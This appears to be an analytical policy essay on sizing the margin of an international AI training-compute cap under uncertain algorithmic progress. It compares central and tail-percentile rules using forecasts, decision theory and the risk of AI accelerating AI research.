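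METR's figure covers progress from all sources, but only progress in algorithms and data uses up the safety margin. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and still contributes the same amount, algorithms and data must be advancing three times as fast for the overall pace to double. A total speed-up of 1.3x would mean a 1.6x speed-up in algorithms and data, and 3x would mean 5x.

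Forecasters disagree about whether a lasting acceleration has begun. Globaia reports that AI Futures Project used METR's results in its own model to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7x. If the current pace continues, 2027 will bring as much progress as two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the model projects the equivalent of four to five years. Writers at the publication *Scheme* point out that a single jump fits the data equally well. They suggest the jump may have come from one bigger training run, with a real speed-up of only 1.2x to 1.5x.

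*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It considers the existing evidence inadequate for forecasting and notes that nearly all of it comes from information companies choose to release.

### Running existing models under a cap

A cap on training compute does not stop anyone from running existing models, and a company that can no longer train a larger model could use its spare chips to run existing ones as AI researchers. In Tadepalli's model, the feedback loop is driven by the compute used to run AI systems, which a training cap does not limit.

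Running AI researchers would probably also become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall in cost of about 3x per year to algorithms. At that rate, the same chips could run about ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability after two years. Part of the saving would come from training smaller models to match the old ones, and many of those training runs could stay below the cap.

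A cap could still weaken the feedback loop. In Tadepalli's model, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can raise research capacity to no more than

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

times what people could achieve alone, where a is the share of research tasks AI can do and s measures how easily one task can replace another. With his baseline of s = 0.61, models that could do half the tasks would raise research capacity at most about 6-fold. At 80% of the tasks, the limit would be about 62-fold. If a cap stopped a from rising, existing models could make research much faster but could not keep accelerating it.

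But a would start to rise again once developers could train better AI researchers within the cap. In the earlier example, where the existing model used 10^26 FLOP, permitted runs would reach that point after 2 OOM of progress, leaving only 1 OOM of the margin. Developers might get better AI researchers sooner by giving old models better tools, or by training them further if the agreement did not count that as part of the original run.

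Inspectors could miss this kind of acceleration because it requires no new chips. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) points out that companies can currently rule out extremely fast progress by a rival from a rough estimate of its compute. That check would no longer work if AI systems doing research could make rapid progress on existing hardware. A limit on research compute would help only if it covered the compute used to run those systems.

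### What a speed-up does to a margin of 3 OOM

A speed-up multiplies the progress rate g, measured in OOM per year, so doubling the speed of 10x-per-year progress gives 100x per year, not 20x. The table shows how long a margin of 3 OOM lasts in two cases: when AI speeds up progress from the day the cap begins, and when it does so only after the first year.

| Speed-up | 10x per year, from the start | 10x per year, after one year | 3x per year, from the start | 3x per year, after one year |
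|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Twofold | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Threefold | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 1.2 years | 7.5 months | 1.5 years |

The table assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once and then stays constant. If the measured progress rate already includes some help from AI, the factor should include only the further speed-up, because the full factor would count that help twice.

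If the speed-up starts later, negotiators get more time, but never more than the length of the delay. When algorithmic progress before the speed-up is 10x per year, a one-year delay makes the margin last six months longer if the speed-up is twofold and about eleven months longer if it is tenfold. In either case, the first year uses 1 OOM of the margin and leaves 2. Those 2 OOM then last twelve months with a twofold speed-up, eight months with a threefold one and about ten weeks with a tenfold one.

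This leaves little time to detect the change and lower the cap. Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress every two months and treat a doubling of its pace as a warning sign. The basic test is met when a company makes three years' worth of progress within 18 months. At 10x per year, that would be 3 OOM, more than the 2 OOM of margin left after the first year. A quicker test, for cases where AI is very likely the cause, requires one year's worth of progress within six months, which would use up half of that margin. If progress sped up tenfold, most of the margin could disappear between one measurement and the next.

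## How large a margin follows from a central estimate, and how large from a pessimistic one?

Negotiators have to choose one margin even though the rate of progress is uncertain. Under a central rule, they base it on the median forecast, which actual progress has a 50% chance of exceeding. Under a tail rule, they base it on a high percentile of the forecast. Progress has a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th percentile, for example, and a 1% chance of exceeding the 99th.

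The comparison below is an illustration that starts from published forecasts, but the calculation does not appear in any published source, and its probabilities for a slowdown or an acceleration are assumptions. As in the earlier example, training becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms available when the cap is set. The cap has to hold for two years before negotiators can lower it.

### From a forecast to a margin

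Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI is 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. In orders of magnitude (OOM), that is 1.0 per year, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.70. Both ends are 0.70 from the central estimate, so a normal distribution fits all three numbers. In a normal distribution, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.70/1.28, or about 0.545 OOM per year.

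Suppose the rate g is unknown but stays the same for both years. Total progress is then 2 × g, and the margin in OOM is

m = 2 × (1.0 + 0.545 × z)

where z is the number of standard deviations between the median and the chosen percentile. It is 0 for the median, 1.28 for the 90th percentile, 1.64 for the 95th and 2.33 for the 99th.

Aaron Scher forecasts catch-up progress of 20x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. This forecast is also symmetrical in orders of magnitude, and corresponds to a normal distribution with a mean of 1.30 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 0.78. Scher made it for a single year, so using it here assumes that the rate holds for a second year.

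| Percentile | Margin from Ho's guess | Cap | Margin from Scher's forecast | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 2.0 OOM | 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 OOM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 90th | 3.4 OOM | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.6 OOM | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 95th | 3.8 OOM | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.2 OOM | 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 99th | 4.5 OOM | 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.2 OOM | 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP |

With Ho's guess, moving from the median to the 90th percentile adds 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) to the margin, which makes the largest permitted training run 25 times smaller. With Scher's forecast, the same move adds 2 OOM and makes the run 100 times smaller.

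The median and the 90th percentile come directly from the forecasters' numbers, but the 95th and 99th depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, because an 80% interval gives the chance that the rate lies outside it but not how far outside. Fitted to Ho's guessed median and 80% interval, a normal distribution gives a margin of 3.8 OOM at the 95th percentile and 4.5 at the 99th. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values more likely, gives 4.0 and 5.9. Ho says his numbers might change from one day to the next, so they can't support a precise estimate of the 99th percentile. The normal distribution also implies a 3% chance that algorithms get worse, which is implausible but doesn't affect the upper percentiles.

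The choice of forecast can matter more than the choice of percentile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x per year for algorithmic efficiency gains, based on a 2024 study. Negotiators who took 6x as their pessimistic case would leave a margin of 1.6 OOM for two years, less than the 2.0 OOM that the central rule requires with Ho's guess. If progress were 10x per year, their cap would fail after about 19 months.

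### Adding a possible slowdown and a possible acceleration

Ho's interval describes the present rate of progress. It does not include the chance that a cap slows progress by stopping the growth of training compute, or that AI-run research speeds it up. To include these, suppose there is a 30% chance that the rate halves on the day the cap begins, a 20% chance that it triples, and a 50% chance that progress continues on trend.

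Each change multiplies whatever the trend rate turns out to be. The halved rate therefore has a mean of 0.5 OOM per year and a standard deviation of 0.273, and the tripled rate has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.636. The chance that yearly progress is below x is

F(x) = 0.5 × Φ((x − 1)/0.545) + 0.3 × Φ((x − 0.5)/0.273) + 0.2 × Φ((x − 3)/1.636)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The median is the x for which F(x) = 0.5, and the 90th percentile is the x for which F(x) = 0.9. When only one of the two changes is possible, its probability stays the same and the trend takes the rest.

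| Scenario | Yearly median | Yearly 90th percentile | Two-year margin, central rule | Two-year margin, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 30% chance that the rate halves | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 20% chance that the rate triples | 1.13 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Both possible | 0.88 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

All figures are in OOM, and the two-year margins come from the yearly rates before rounding.

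Allowing for a slowdown reduces the central margin by about 0.4 OOM and the 90th-percentile margin by about 0.2 OOM. If the estimate already allows for an acceleration, adding the possible slowdown reduces the 90th-percentile margin by less than 0.01 OOM. Allowing only for an acceleration raises the central margin by less than 0.3 OOM and the 90th-percentile margin by 2.6 OOM.

A median depends on how many cases lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. Many of the accelerated cases would have been above the median anyway, and speeding those up does not move the median. With a 20% chance of acceleration and no possible slowdown, the central rule would never require a margin of more than 2.35 OOM, even if progress became a thousand times as fast.

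The 90th percentile depends on the fastest tenth of cases. If acceleration has a 20% chance, half of the accelerated cases fill that tenth, so the 90th percentile is almost exactly the median of the accelerated cases, 3.0 OOM per year. A slowdown affects cases far below that level, so making it more severe would not lower the 90th percentile much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme form of scale-dependent progress in which capabilities eventually stop improving once training compute stops growing. If the 30% slowdown stopped progress completely from the first day, and acceleration were impossible, the central margin would fall to 1.4 OOM, but the 90th-percentile margin would still be 3.2.

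### Testing the probabilities

The 20% chance of acceleration has some support in a small survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions, how likely it was that the pace of progress would triple. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

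These percentages do not apply directly to the illustration. Both groups thought growth in training compute was unlikely to accelerate much, so algorithms and data would have to more than triple their pace for the total pace of progress to triple. The probability that algorithmic progress alone triples is therefore higher than the survey figures. But those figures cover any two-year period before 2029, and in the illustration the acceleration has to start when the cap does, which is less likely.

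The next table keeps the chance of a slowdown at 30% and changes only the chance that progress triples.

| Chance that progress triples | Central rule | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 OOM | 3.2 OOM |
| 8% | 1.6 OOM | 3.7 OOM |
| 10% | 1.7 OOM | 3.9 OOM |
| 15% | 1.7 OOM | 4.8 OOM |
| 20% | 1.8 OOM | 6.0 OOM |
| 35% | 2.0 OOM | 7.9 OOM |
| 50% | 2.4 OOM | 8.8 OOM |

Using the superforecasters' 8% probability of an acceleration instead of the experts' 20% reduces the 90th-percentile margin by 2.3 OOM, which raises the cap about 200-fold. The central margin changes by only 0.1 OOM. The 90th-percentile margin rises fastest between 10% and 20%, as accelerated cases come to make up most of the fastest tenth of cases. Two groups of forecasters who both consider an acceleration unlikely can therefore support very different caps if the margin is set at the 90th percentile.

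By contrast, raising the chance of a slowdown from zero to 50%, with the chance of acceleration fixed at 20%, reduces the central margin from 2.3 to 1.4 orders of magnitude and leaves the 90th-percentile margin at 6.0.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that 20% may be too low. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which matches a threshold in the company's safety policy, provided that AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but the company said only that it might do so imminently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been the most confident of the group, previously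 gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

There is also evidence against a rapid acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% on monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models, and OpenAI says people remain central to the research. These figures show that the agents improved rapidly, but not that AI has tripled the speed of algorithmic progress.

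The central rule would also require 6.0 OOM if a tripling became certain, but it requires only 2.4 OOM at a 50% chance. The required margin therefore rises little as evidence of acceleration grows, until acceleration is more likely than not, and then it rises quickly.

Ho's own estimate is a rough check on the assumed acceleration. He gives about a 15% chance that progress would reach 5 OOM in a single year if AI automated AI research. In the tripled case, the chance of at least 5 OOM in a year is 11%. The figures are close, though Ho's condition, automated research, is stronger than a tripling.

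### A later acceleration, and one linked to the trend

Acceleration may begin after the cap takes effect. If the rate of progress triples after one year, the accelerated scenario totals 4g over two years (g in the first and 3g in the second) instead of 6g. With both scenarios still possible, the 90th-percentile margin falls from 6.0 to 4.3 OOM. A doubling from the first day would give the same margin, because it also totals 4g. If the tripling began after eighteen months, the margin would fall to 3.7 OOM, not much above the 3.4 OOM for the trend alone.

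The central margin hardly changes with the date of the acceleration, but it depends on when a slowdown begins. If both came after one year, the central margin would be 2.0 OOM, the same as for the trend alone. Redwood Research suggests a lag of two to three years before a slowdown, so expecting one would not justify a smaller two-year margin.

The illustration also assumes that an acceleration is equally likely whatever the trend rate. But in Tadepalli's model, lasting acceleration was much more common when efficiency was already improving quickly. Suppose a tripling can happen only if the trend rate is above 1.0 OOM per year, and has a 40% chance when it is. The overall chance of a tripling is still 20%. With the 30% chance of a slowdown unchanged, the central margin falls to 1.6 OOM because the slower cases can no longer accelerate. The 90th-percentile margin rises to 8.2 OOM because every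 accelerated case now starts from a fast trend.

With the original probabilities and no such link, the 99th percentile of the combined forecast requires a margin of 11.4 OOM. The cap would then be about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in about four seconds. Tripling a normal distribution also triples its most extreme values, without accounting for any limit on how efficient algorithms can become. Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 OOM after AI can automate research, so the formula's 99th percentile may already imply more progress than is possible.

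### Why "central" has to mean the median

The central rule would give a different margin if negotiators used an average instead of the median, and the result would depend on what they averaged. In OOM per year, the mean and the median of Ho's distribution are both 1.0. For the efficiency factor itself, the median is 10x but the mean is

10 × e^((0.545 × ln 10)²/2) ≈ 22x

The mean is higher than the median because rates far above 10x raise the mean more than rates far below lower it. For example, a rate of 50x is 40 above the median, but a rate of 2x is only 8 below it.

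The gap widens over time. If the rate is unknown but constant, the mean gain over two years is about 2,300x, or 3.4 OOM, which is almost the same margin as the 90th-percentile rule requires. Squaring the one-year mean of 22x would give only 484x, or 2.7 OOM, because squaring treats the two years as independent.

Negotiators could instead average the danger level, the compute a dangerous model would need after two years. If progress is never negative, the mean danger level is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a margin of only 1.0 OOM. Cases with slow progress dominate this average because they leave the danger level high. With the same forecast, averaging the efficiency gain gives a margin of 3.4 OOM. If negotiators use the median, the margin is 2.0 OOM whichever quantity they use.

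Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, faced the same problem when they forecast the prices of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of each price as normally distributed and forecast the median price. Forecasting the mean would also have required estimating the variance, and uncertainty about the rate would have made the expected price grow without limit over long periods.

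The mean is even less useful when progress could accelerate. With a 20% chance that progress triples and no chance that it slows, the median yearly factor is about 13x, but the mean is about 240,000x because nearly all of it comes from a few extreme cases.

### Why an unknown constant rate needs more margin

The two-year margins so far assume that one unknown rate applies to both years. A high rate would raise progress in both, so the uncertainty in total progress is 2 × 0.545, or 1.09 OOM. If the rate were instead drawn independently from Ho's distribution each year, a slower second year would often partly offset a fast first one, and the uncertainty in the total would be √2 × 0.545, or 0.77 OOM.

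The median is 2.0 OOM whether the rate is constant or independent each year, but the 90th percentile is 3.4 OOM for a constant rate and 3.0 for independent rates. For a cap that had to hold for five years, the 90th percentiles would be 8.5 and 6.6 OOM. Simulating each year separately can therefore make a cap look safer than it is if the main uncertainty is about a rate that persists.

Ho's interval mainly reflects uncertainty about the present rate. Another year will not average this uncertainty away, so assuming a constant rate is closer to what he estimates. Real rates also change from year to year, however. Farmer and Lafond separate the two sources of error in a formula. If a forecaster estimates a rate from m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

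τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from yearly shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated rate and grows faster, because the same error repeats every year. The terms are equal when τ = m, so error in the rate dominates once the forecast covers more years than the data. Many recent estimates of algorithmic progress use only two or three years of data, so both errors matter for a cap that has to hold for two years.

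Farmer and Lafond also found evidence that price changes in successive years are positively correlated. If algorithmic progress behaved this way, drawing each year's rate independently would understate the margin. A correlation of 0.5 between the two years' rates would raise the 90th-percentile margin from 3.0 to 3.2 OOM.

The margin could also exceed the 3.4 OOM for a constant rate, because yearly shocks would add to the uncertainty about the underlying rate. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more from year to year, a relationship Farmer and Lafond fitted in two ways. For a technology improving 10x per year, the two fits imply yearly shocks with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 OOM. Adding these shocks to Ho's uncertainty raises the 90th-percentile margin to 3.6 and 4.0 OOM, respectively. These figures extrapolate far beyond Farmer and Lafond's data, since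 their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3x per year, and they studied prices, not the compute needed for an AI capability.

### What the margins mean for the cap

Each cap is an assumed danger level of 10^27 FLOP minus the margin. The table again uses the original scenarios, with a constant rate and changes that begin on the first day.

| Scenario | Cap under the central rule | Cap under the 90th-percentile rule |
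|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Possible slowdown | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Possible acceleration | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Both possible | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |

When both are possible, the central rule permits training runs about 18,000 times as large as the tail rule does, compared with 25 times when progress follows the trend. Starting from Scher's forecast instead of Ho's guess would lower both caps further, to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP under the central rule and 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP under the tail rule.

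Even the central rule would restrict current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which is more than five times the central cap with both scenarios. That cap would still allow a run about four times as large as DeepSeek-R1's. If the forecast is right, the cap has an even chance of holding for two years.

The 3 OOM margin in the earlier example, which puts the cap at 10^24 FLOP, has an 82% chance of lasting two years if progress follows the trend. Allowing for the possibility that progress triples lowers the chance to 75%. Raising it to 90% would take another 3 OOM, most of which would protect against that tripling.

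A cap of 10^21 FLOP would also be hard to enforce. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 would reach it in about twelve days, and 16 H100s, a group small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, would reach it in less than a day. In the accelerated cases that determine the 90th percentile, the danger level falls to around 10^21 FLOP within two years, so the cap would give the protection the calculation assumes only if inspectors monitored very small groups of chips.

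## Which sizing rule is better justified?

The central rule and the tail rule start from the same forecast, so the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If progress before the next revision exceeds the margin, the cap permits dangerous training runs, and the difference in OOM is the shortfall. If progress is less than the margin, the cap has forbidden some safe runs, and the unused part is the excess. The median is the right choice if an OOM of shortfall is about as harmful as an OOM of excess. Most arguments for a larger margin are reasons to think that a shortfall is more harmful.

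### The critical ratio

Shopkeepers face a similar problem when they order stock before they know the demand. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) works out how much stock to hold when only the probabilities of different levels of demand are known. Suppose a newsagent buys papers for $1, sells them for $5 and throws away any left over. Each missed sale loses $4 of profit, and each unsold copy loses $1. The newsagent should order enough copies to have an 80% chance of meeting all the demand, even though this usually leaves some unsold.

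The same reasoning applies to a cap. Let X be the total progress during the revision interval, m the margin, and F(m) the probability that X is no greater than m. Each OOM of shortfall costs a, and each OOM of excess costs b. A little more margin saves money at the rate a if progress exceeds the margin, which has probability 1 − F(m). Otherwise it costs money at the rate b. The best margin is where the two balance:

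a × (1 − F(m)) = b × F(m), so F(m) = a/(a + b)

The fraction a/(a + b) is the critical ratio. It gives the median when a and b are equal, the 90th percentile when the ratio of a to b is nine to one, and the 99th when it is 99 to one. The central rule treats an OOM of dangerous training as no worse than an OOM of unnecessary restriction, although it may look neutral.

No agreed estimate of a or b exists for a compute cap, and they are unlikely to stay constant. Lowering a cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP affects a few companies, but lowering it from 10^22 to 10^21 affects many more people. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for monitoring partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If b rises as the cap falls, the best percentile is lower than a ratio based on today's values of a and b suggests.

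Negotiators might also choose too small a margin even if they agreed on the downsides of each size. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, found that people in experiments tend to order too close to average demand.

### When a shortfall is one irreversible event

Under the critical ratio, a shortfall of 1 OOM counts as ten times as bad as one of 0.1 OOM. That weighting is wrong if the main danger is a single model that nobody can contain, because even a small shortfall could allow someone to train it.

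Suppose instead that any shortfall causes one catastrophe with a fixed cost L, and that each OOM of margin costs b whether or not progress uses it up. The expected cost is

L × (1 − F(m)) + b × m

Margin is worth adding as long as each further OOM reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than b/L. The best margin now depends on how quickly the probability falls in the tail, so no single percentile is right for a given b/L.

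The table applies this to a two-year interval, using the guess of 10x progress per year that Anson Ho made for Epoch AI. The second column uses a normal distribution. The third uses a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, fitted to the same guess. The last uses the normal distribution with a 20% chance that progress triples from the first day.

| Cost of the catastrophe, in OOM of margin | Normal distribution | Heavier tail | 20% chance of tripling |
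|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 OOM | 3.0 OOM | 3.1 OOM |
| 10 | 3.8 OOM | 3.5 OOM | 3.8 OOM |
| 100 | 4.9 OOM | 5.5 OOM | 10.4 OOM |
| 1,000 | 5.7 OOM | 8.6 OOM | 14.3 OOM |

With the normal distribution, the median is never the best choice, because that is where adding margin reduces the chance of catastrophe fastest. If a catastrophe is less harmful than about 3.8 OOM of margin, the best choice is no margin. Above that, the best margin is at about the 79th percentile or higher. The median could still be best if the harm from each extra OOM of margin rose steeply at that point.

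If a catastrophe is only as harmful as 10 OOM of margin, the chance of acceleration hardly matters, because protecting against it would do more harm than it prevents. If a catastrophe is as harmful as 100 OOM, the same chance more than doubles the margin. If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, a margin of 10.4 OOM gives a cap of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in under a minute. No real agreement could set a cap that low, so the assumption that every OOM of margin does equal harm clearly no longer holds at that margin.

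### Rules that avoid pricing a catastrophe

Negotiators who cannot agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do may still agree on what chance of a shortfall they will accept. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, developed a method for finding the cheapest plan that meets a requirement with at least a chosen probability. Applied to a cap, the method would find the smallest margin that keeps the chance of a shortfall at or below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, this margin is the same as the one given by the tail rule at the 90th percentile.

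A chance constraint ignores the size of the shortfall, and its limit on the chance of a shortfall needs a justification. If harm is constant per OOM, choosing a 10% limit amounts to assuming that an OOM of shortfall is nine times as harmful as an OOM of excess margin. A 10% chance in each of five revision intervals also gives a 41% chance of at least one shortfall if the outcomes are independent. Keeping the total at 10% would require a limit of about 2% per interval and, with Ho's guess, a two-year margin of 4.2 OOM.

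*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) describes the minimax regret rule, which requires the decision-maker to estimate losses but not probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in hindsight. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose two-year progress will be between 0.6 and 3.4 OOM, the range implied by Ho's 80% interval. If an OOM of shortfall in the margin is as bad as an OOM of excess, minimax regret gives the midpoint, 2.0 OOM. If shortfall is nine times as bad, it gives 3.1. Extending the range to 6.0 OOM to allow for acceleration raises these margins to 3.3 and 5.5. The increase is the same whether acceleration has a 1% or a 40% chance, so the dispute over its probability becomes one over whether to include it at all. If any shortfall would cause a catastrophe worse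 than the burden of covering the whole range, minimax regret requires a margin large enough for the fastest case.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) gives a more radical reason to concentrate on extreme cases. He considers a decision-maker whose limited data about how far temperatures could rise leave both the average and the spread of possible outcomes uncertain. Allowing for both uncertainties turns a normal distribution into one with a "fat tail", in which probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman also makes the standard economic assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected benefit of preventing catastrophe can then be infinite, unless the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome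 can be.

Part of this argument applies to algorithmic progress. Many estimates rest on two or three years of data, so a fat-tailed distribution is reasonable, and the table shows how much it can add to the margin when the loss from a catastrophe is very large. But the infinite result does not follow if the loss has a maximum. In the table, no outcome has a greater loss than one catastrophe, so the best margin is finite. Physical limits on the efficiency of algorithms would also cut off the tail at some point.

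*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) objects that Weitzman's result holds only under restrictive conditions, including very strong aversion to the worst outcomes. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2011) argues that the result disappears if the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, and that other possible catastrophes also compete for society's resources. A large margin could itself have severe consequences, such as a permanent ban on beneficial technology, so extreme outcomes do not all favour a tighter cap. Negotiators have good reason to examine the tail because of Weitzman's argument, but they cannot use it to choose a percentile.

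### Hunter's allowance for sea-level rise

Coastal planners also have to set a fixed level of protection against something that changes at an uncertain rate. Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, calculates how much to raise a structure so that it floods as often, on average, as it would if the sea level did not rise.

On most coasts, the expected number of floods N above a height z falls roughly exponentially:

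N = exp((μ − z)/λ)

Here μ is the height at which one flood is expected in the chosen period, and λ is the extra height that reduces the number of floods by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose the sea will rise by an uncertain amount with mean Δ and standard deviation σ. A rise above the mean adds more floods than an equally large error in the other direction removes, so uncertainty raises the expected number. For a normal distribution, the allowance that cancels both the rise and this extra risk is

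allowance = Δ + σ²/(2λ)

For one projection from 1990 to 2100, the mean sea-level rise is 0.542 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.168. The average allowance across 198 tide-gauge sites is 0.686 metres, which is 26% more than the mean and at about the 80th percentile of the projection. If the number of floods changed linearly with height, the second term would disappear and the mean would be enough.

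Hunter's method needs no chosen percentile, and governments use it. The UK Met Office publishes allowances of this kind from 2040 onwards.

To apply the formula to a cap, suppose the expected number of dangerous training runs grows tenfold with each OOM of progress. Under Ho's guess, two-year progress has a mean of 2.0 OOM and a standard deviation of 1.09 OOM, so a margin of 3.4 OOM keeps the expected number at its starting level. The margin is 2.4 OOM if each OOM of progress only doubles the number, and 4.7 OOM if it multiplies the number by 100. Hunter could estimate λ from decades of tide records, but there is no record of dangerous training runs to estimate it from for a cap.

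The formula also becomes unusable when progress might accelerate. With tenfold growth per OOM, a 20% chance that progress triples raises the margin from 3.4 to 17.6 OOM, because the average number of dangerous runs then depends almost entirely on a few extreme cases. Hunter prefers to count floods because a coast can flood many times and each flood does damage. If the first dangerous model does irreversible harm, later ones add little, and the chance of at least one is a better measure. Without acceleration, the margin needed to keep that chance at its starting level is about 3.2 OOM if the level is 1%, and about 2.8 OOM if it is 10%.

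The margin can also be set to control either the average risk or the risk on the last day. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (Buchanan, Kopp and colleagues, 2015) extends Hunter's method to cover the whole life of a structure. An allowance based on average risk leaves a building safer than its target in the early years and less safe in the later ones. For the cap with tenfold growth per OOM, keeping the average risk over two years at its starting level takes a margin of about 2.4 OOM, while keeping the last day's risk at that level takes 3.4 OOM.

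### The case for caution

MIRI compares setting a cap with driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where a sensible driver would brake hard. The comparison is mainly about uncertainty over where danger begins, but algorithmic progress makes the situation worse because it lowers that threshold over time, so that less compute is needed to reach it.

The argument is that setting a cap too high may be harder to correct than setting it too low. MIRI warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it is trained, whereas negotiators can raise a cap that turns out to be too low. MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. Companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

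This supports a margin above the median, but does not establish how far above. A driver loses very little by braking, so the comparison leaves out the losses that limit the size of a margin. MIRI describes its own proposed cap as a gamble that existing algorithms and data cannot produce superintelligence within it, and says negotiators should study the question much more closely.

### What a very tight cap could cost

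Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers a comparison with risky surgery for a fatal disease, because people also die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Building it immediately, at a risk x of killing everyone, increases their life expectancy if

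(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He favours approaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. A cap far below the level of danger would stop developers before they reached that stage.

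These calculations count only people alive today, as Bostrom makes clear. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations. He also thinks Bostrom's 2.5% yearly risk of death is too high, and instead uses 0.75%, along with a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On these figures, a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects at least the first few years of delay to reduce it by that much. But he agrees that waiting has a downside, and criticises demands for near-certainty that ignore how quickly the risk is falling.

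Carlsmith's threshold gives a rough way to compare margins. If algorithms improve 10x per year, each extra order of magnitude of margin delays the point at which permitted runs reach any given capability by about a year. If one shortfall in twenty leads to a catastrophe, then under Ho's guess, moving from the median to the 90th percentile reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points per year of delay, which is above Carlsmith's range. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile reduces it by only about 0.3 points per year, which is enough for someone who gives most weight to humanity's long-term future, but not for someone concerned only with people alive today. Whatever fraction of shortfalls lead to catastrophe, each of the last few percentage points of protection requires far more delay than each of the first.

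Bostrom also lists ways in which pauses can backfire. If a pause begins too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support a later one that matters more. Research may move to secret programmes or less cooperative states. A temporary limit may become permanent, or enforcing it may require a system of control that governments later abuse. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. An unnecessarily large margin would add to that jump, because each excess OOM that negotiators remove immediately lets developers train with ten times as much compute.

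MIRI's draft would limit the lost benefits by allowing existing models and inviting exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Carlsmith thinks agreements that allow harmless uses and have a plan for resuming development are more likely to win support. He shares many of Bostrom's worries, particularly about the concentration of power, but thinks governments should prepare to restrain AI development if safety requires it.

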